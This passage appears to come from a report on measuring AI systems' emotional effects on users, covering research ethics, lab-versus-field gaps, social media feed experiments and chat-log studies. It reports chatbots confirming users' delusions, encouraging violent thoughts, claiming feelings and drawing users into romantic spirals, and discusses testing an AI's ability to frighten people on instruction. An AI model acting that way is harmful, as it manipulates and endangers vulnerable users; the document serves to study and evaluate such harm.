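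OpenAI's method isn't a full substitute, because other people judged the arguments and the people who wrote the original posts never replied. This partly supports the researchers' case. But they could have recruited forum members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI. Those volunteers would have been fewer and more suspicious, which would have weakened the measurement. That doesn't make hiding the truth truly necessary, as the Belmont Report requires, and the report specifically warns against confusing necessity with the researchers' convenience.

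### How ethical limits distort the results

A malicious user of an AI system doesn't face these restrictions. He can make up a story about a kidnapped child, target the most anxious person he can find, and continue for months. An ethical test will therefore usually understate how much fear or distress he could cause.

Excluding vulnerable people can hide the worst reactions without changing the average much. Suppose an AI's message would raise fear by 10 points in 90% of people and by 40 points in the 10% who are prone to anxiety. The average rise would be 13 points. A test that excluded the anxiety-prone people would measure a rise of 10, which is fairly close, but it would miss every severe reaction. Mitchell's study compromised by excluding people with current symptoms but including 27 with a history of depression. The sad induction changed how those 27 judged their memories in ways it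 didn't for the other participants, which suggests that a test without them would have missed those effects.

Advance warnings have a less predictable effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings made people more uneasy beforehand but hardly changed how they felt about the material itself. A general warning about upsetting content may therefore have little effect on a test's results. But warning participants that an AI will try to manipulate them gives them a reason to doubt whatever they read. That doubt could weaken the measured effect, while the warning could also inflate it by telling them which emotion the researcher expects.

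Keeping the truth from participants avoids these effects, but then they can't fully consent. Researchers usually compromise by telling them that the study will mislead them in some way, without saying how. Participants' consent is still less informed than if they had read the whole plan, and they may spend the session trying to work out the deception.

Researchers can also make the test milder by using only weak messages and trying to predict the effect of stronger ones from the results. The prediction may be too high or too low. In Kirk's month-long trial, attachment rose with the AI's warmth up to a moderate level and then fell, so a prediction based only on the lower settings would have overestimated attachment at the warmest one. Fear might instead rise suddenly once a threat becomes personal, so a test using only impersonal threats could lead researchers to underestimate it.

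Another option is to increase the strength of the messages in steps, as doctors do when they test doses of a new drug. A small group receives the weakest messages, and the next group receives stronger ones only if nobody in the first reacted badly. Each participant also stops on reaching a set level of fear, such as 60 out of 100. This protects people better than using one fixed strength, but it cuts off the highest scores. If the strongest message would take half the readers to 50 and the other half to 90, their true average would be 70, but a test that stopped everyone at 60 would record about 55. Reporting what share of people reached the limit, and at which step, would be more informative than the average. Asking people to rate their fear repeatedly can also change it.

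Harmless substitutes, such as the app in the scam simulation or Akbulut and colleagues' invented funds, are useful when the real outcome would be too damaging, but they can overstate the danger. People may install an app as a favour to a friend but become much more careful when the friend asks for their savings, so the share who would have lost money could be well below the 46% who installed the AI's app.

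The limits therefore make a negative result harder to interpret than a positive one. If a mild, well-supervised test shows that an AI can raise fear far more than anger, a less scrupulous user could probably do at least as much with the same system. If the test finds no effect, the system may be harmless, or the test may have been too mild to detect the ability.

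## From the laboratory to real use

Ethical limits can make a test misleading, and so can differences between the test and real use. Researchers testing the baby monitor message would pay someone to read it to the end. At home, she might delete it after four words, or she might hear the same claim at three in the morning from a chatbot she has confided in for a year. A test could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

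### How a test differs from real use

| In a test | In real use | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers pay people to concentrate | People skim or do something else | Overstates the effect |
| Everyone receives the message | Most people may never open it | Overstates |
| The AI is a novelty | People have got used to it | Overstates |
| Contact lasts minutes | Contact can last months | Understates |
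| Little is at stake | Someone's money, health or child may be at stake | Understates fear |
| The AI knows almost nothing about the person | The AI may remember a year of chats | Probably understates |
| Most volunteers are well | Some users are ill, lonely or in crisis | Understates |
| People only read text | People also hear voices and see pictures | Either way |
| Everyone lives in one country | Users live all over the world | Either way |

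The clearest evidence on forced exposure comes from politics. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, and that most experiments measure only acceptance. In one of their experiments, a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. If one in 100 people offered such a chat took it up, and they responded as the participants did, support among everyone offered it would rise by about 0.13 points.

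The same researchers estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. But they judged traditional methods much easier to expand. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* raises a similar doubt about whether people would engage as much outside a paid survey.

This discount varies between AI systems. A propaganda chatbot has to win strangers' attention, but a companion app already has its users' attention because they open it every day. A tester should therefore work out how the system would reach people before deciding how much forced exposure has inflated the result.

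A short test can overstate some effects because the system is new to people, and understate others because they take time to develop. In Kirk's month-long trial, a single session would have overstated the appeal of the friendly versions and understated people's attachment to them. Gausen adds that emotional conversations in that trial improved people's mood immediately but had no long-term psychological or social benefit.

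The evidence on personal data is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another, by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalisation made little difference. Both studies were about persuasion, and personal details may matter more for fear, since a warning about a reader's own child is probably more frightening than one about children in general.

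Voice could raise or lower results. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated checks for emotional cues, such as pet names or signs of loneliness, on 398,707 conversations. Most of the cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, but this may be because people who want to talk about their feelings prefer to speak. In the researchers' 28-day trial with 981 people, voice was associated with better emotional well-being after they adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT. That adjustment could distort the result, because voice may affect how long people use it.

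Akbulut and colleagues also found significant differences between the UK, the US and India, and warn that results from one region may not apply to another. They adapted their studies slightly for each country and recruited through crowd-working platforms, so the differences may partly reflect the topics or the kind of people who do online work in each country. Either way, a company that tests its system only on Americans has little basis for predicting how Indian users will react.

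### How well laboratory results hold up

In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Greg Mitchell examined 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results in psychology, drawn from 82 meta-analyses. The results mostly agreed, but in 30 comparisons (14%) the field effect was in the opposite direction. Large laboratory effects appeared in the field more reliably than medium and small ones.

Research on workplaces held up best outside the laboratory, while social psychology produced most of the reversals. The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* reports Mitchell's explanation that workplace researchers often try to recreate the real setting, while social psychologists often try to evoke the same feeling with different material. A test of an AI system can be unusually realistic in one respect, because participants can talk to the same chatbot the public will use,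 but the invented product and the fee for taking part are still artificial.

Effects can also shrink without changing direction. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compared 203 pairs of average effects from research on work and found a larger average correlation in the laboratory (0.25) than in the field (0.14). These correlations correspond to differences of roughly 0.52 and 0.28 standard deviations between two groups. This is compatible with Mitchell's finding that workplace research holds up best, because he examined whether the effects that are larger in the laboratory are also larger in the field, which would still be true if every effect shrank by half.

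A tester shouldn't simply halve the result of an AI experiment, though. The shrinkage is an average over many workplace topics, and an AI system that people use for months may affect them in ways that no short experiment can measure.

### Anger and sadness on social media

Field experiments on social media come closer to measuring what people feel in real use. Facebook's emotional contagion experiment counted words in people's posts, but later researchers asked people how they felt.

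Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy, and the researchers classed a post as hostile if it showed at least four. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

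After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension moved hostile posts down some people's feeds and added them to others' for a week. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Coloured posts occasionally prompted participants to rate how they felt from 0 to 100. The table shows how each group's ratings differed from its control group's.

| Change to the feed | Anger | Sadness |
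|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| More hostile posts | +5.1 | +4.4 |

These effects are small, but they are good evidence. People were reading their own feeds, and 74% noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, anger and sadness changed by similar amounts, so hostile posts seem to have caused general upset rather than anger in particular. The researchers didn't ask about fear.

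Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment and concluded that the changes were probably short-lived. That fits how quickly emotions fade in the laboratory. But participants in that survey rated how often they had felt each emotion on social media over the past week, on a five-point scale, which may have been too coarse to detect a small effect. The questions in the feed appeared just after the spot where a hostile post had been or would have been shown, when any reaction should be strongest.

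In the final survey, people's feelings about the opposing party still differed by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. A brief emotion may therefore leave a more lasting change in attitude, although the experiment can't show that the anger caused it.

People wrote the posts and a language model identified which ones to move, so an AI system can change how angry people feel without writing anything.

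Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied a longer period. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election and paid them to stop using the platform, some for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.041 among Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

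In a meta-analysis cited for comparison, the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most or all of the time they saved on other phone apps, so the experiment mainly compared these two apps with others. An experiment that took away a chatbot might likewise show little change if people switched to a different one.

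The results of even a good field experiment can go out of date. In a commentary on the X experiment, quoted by EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what is true of Facebook may not be true of TikTok, and that findings about Twitter from four years ago may not apply to X today. AI systems change faster than social networks, so findings about them probably go out of date sooner.

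### A small average and a few severe cases

A message's total effect depends on how many people see it and how strongly it affects each of them. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content but is rarely that much more persuasive. This reasoning suits elections, where small changes in many people's opinions add up, but it suits fear less well, because slightly worrying a million people isn't the same as terrifying a thousand.

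Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and an update raises their fear by 0.02 standard deviations on average. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, which nobody would notice. Now suppose that a different update has no effect on most people but raises fear by 2 standard deviations, or 50 points, in 5,000 of them. Spread over all users, this second update raises fear by:

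5,000 × 2 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0001 standard deviations

| | People affected | Rise for each | Average rise | People per group to detect the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update, if it affects everyone equally | 100 million | 0.02 | 0.02 | 39,250 |
| Second update | 5,000 | 2 | 0.0001 | 1.57 billion |

The last column uses the formula for 80% power, 15.7 ÷ *d*². A large company could detect the first update's effect by experimenting on its own users, but it could never detect the second's from the average, because that would take many times more people than use the chatbot. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain none of the 5,000 about 61% of the time.

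Even if the company can measure the average change in fear, it can't tell from the average who was affected. The first update would also raise average fear by 0.02 if it frightened 1 million people by 2 standard deviations and left the other 99 million alone. That would be a disaster, while a half-point rise for everyone might not matter much. The company should therefore also report how many people became much more afraid, compared with a control group, since some people's fear will jump for other reasons.

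Analyzing smaller groups can help if the company knows which groups to examine. In exploratory analyses, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 seemed to account for the benefit of leaving Facebook, and women under 25 for the benefit of leaving Instagram. The average benefit was tiny in both cases, and earlier experiments had been too small to detect these differences. But if severe reactions occur in people who have nothing obvious in common, researchers have to search for individual cases.

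### Measuring feelings during ordinary use

Longer trials give people more contact with an AI system and time for its novelty to wear off. Five weeks after Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, more than half of the chatbot's effect on opinions remained (0.21 points on a five-point scale, down from 0.36). A trial of fear would need more frequent measurements, because fear can fade and return.

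Diary prompts are a good way to measure people's emotions outside the laboratory. In this method, which psychologists call ecological momentary assessment, people answer a few short questions at various times during their normal day. The coloured posts in the X experiment followed this approach. Participants answered an average of 13 or 14 emotion surveys in ten days, rating one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion each time.

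A developer could do something similar with a chatbot. Volunteers would agree to use one of two versions, chosen at random, and after one conversation in ten they would get a prompt to rate their fear, anger and sadness. The prompts should appear equally often in both groups, as they did on X, since rating an emotion can change it. Researchers should also send some prompts hours later, when the person isn't chatting, because a badly frightened user may close the app before seeing a prompt at the end of the conversation.

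When researchers can't alter a real service, they can build an imitation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to field experiments, notes that a simulated platform gives researchers more control over what participants see. However, participants no longer see posts from their own feeds. An audit like the one of companion apps' replies to goodbyes instead examines real products with simulated users.

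### What researchers find in chat logs

Chat logs record what people did outside paid experiments. They can also contain rare cases that a random sample of a few thousand people would miss.

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. A language model answered questions about each conversation. The researchers kept only its answers, and nobody read the conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, so averages across users describe emotional use poorly. The team also surveyed more than 4,000 users, whose answers correlated with the automated results. This is some evidence that the checks were valid.

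Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a similar method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for distorting beliefs in 0.076% of the 1.5 million, for example because the AI confirmed a user's belief that the government was plotting against them. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this.

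A rate this low, 760 conversations per million, depends heavily on the accuracy of the model that labels the conversations. If the model wrongly labeled 500 harmless conversations per million as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would count as within one level. There were also errors in the other direction, because the initial screening missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

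About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Conversations with more vulnerable users were more likely to have the potential for distortion. This supports the worry about testing only healthy volunteers. However, the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text, which could make them look more closely related than they are.

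Sharma and colleagues could estimate how common worrying conversations are, but could not follow individual users for long. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, instead collected 391,562 messages from just 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One of them had died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to find them. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages.

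The study received wide attention in March 2026. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Dupré (2026) quoted Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these delusional spirals. The study covers a huge number of messages from a small number of people. Everyone in it had reported harm and shown signs of delusion, so it can't show how often such harm occurs or whether the same messages are less common among people who come to no harm. Romantic talk may prolong conversations, or people who are already deeply involved may both talk longer and become romantic.

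Some of the figures are also uncertain. The language model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of a sample of labels. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged users who had expressed violent thoughts. Either would be alarming, but a company checking whether a new model had improved would need to know which was right. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

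### What logs can't show

A user who types "I'm terrified that they're watching me" may be terrified, joking, or writing a story. Another user may be just as frightened and close the app without typing anything. Sharma and colleagues note that people who come to regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so. Satisfaction ratings don't solve the problem either, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

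Engagement is also a poor guide to emotion. In the X experiment, the altered feeds changed people's anger and sadness but had no detectable effect on how long they spent on the site or how often they reposted or liked posts.

Logs also don't show what would have happened without the AI. The frightened user may have been just as afraid before she opened the app, or she may have opened it because she was afraid. She might even have felt worse without it. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't settle this, because frightened people may use chatbots more. Allcott and colleagues tried standard non-experimental methods on their own data and found that the results were biased in unpredictable directions compared with the experiment, so such estimates can't be corrected by a fixed amount.

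A company can estimate how users would have responded to a different version of a system by assigning versions at random and comparing the logs. This measures how the version affected what people typed, but not how they felt. To measure both, the company also has to send users diary prompts and ask for their consent.

### What a developer can say before release

Before release, a developer has no logs of real use, so it has to rely on laboratory results. If its system produced the results in the worked example of fear, anger and sadness, it could say, "In ten-minute text chats with paid British adults, our system raised fear by 18 points out of 100 when we told it to, compared with a neutral chat. It raised anger by 15 points in the same chats." These figures are a rough minimum for what a determined operator could do with a similar audience that was willing to listen.

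A laboratory finding that a system can raise readers' fear by 18 points doesn't justify saying that it will raise its users' fear by that much. The effect in real use depends on how many people ask the system to frighten someone, how often it agrees, and how many of the targets keep reading, which a laboratory test of capability doesn't measure.

Comparisons between versions are usually more reliable than absolute figures. If the previous model raised fear by 9 points in the same test, the developer can say the new one is about twice as effective under those conditions. Payment and forced attention probably inflated both results by similar amounts. The comparison could still not hold in real use if the new model's main advantage is something the test left out, such as a better memory for personal details.

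If a test finds no severe reactions among *n* people, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 people, this upper limit is 0.3%, equivalent to 300,000 people out of 100 million. The limit applies only to people like the participants, in conversations like those in the test. If the researchers excluded anyone with severe anxiety, the developer can't use the result to reassure such users.
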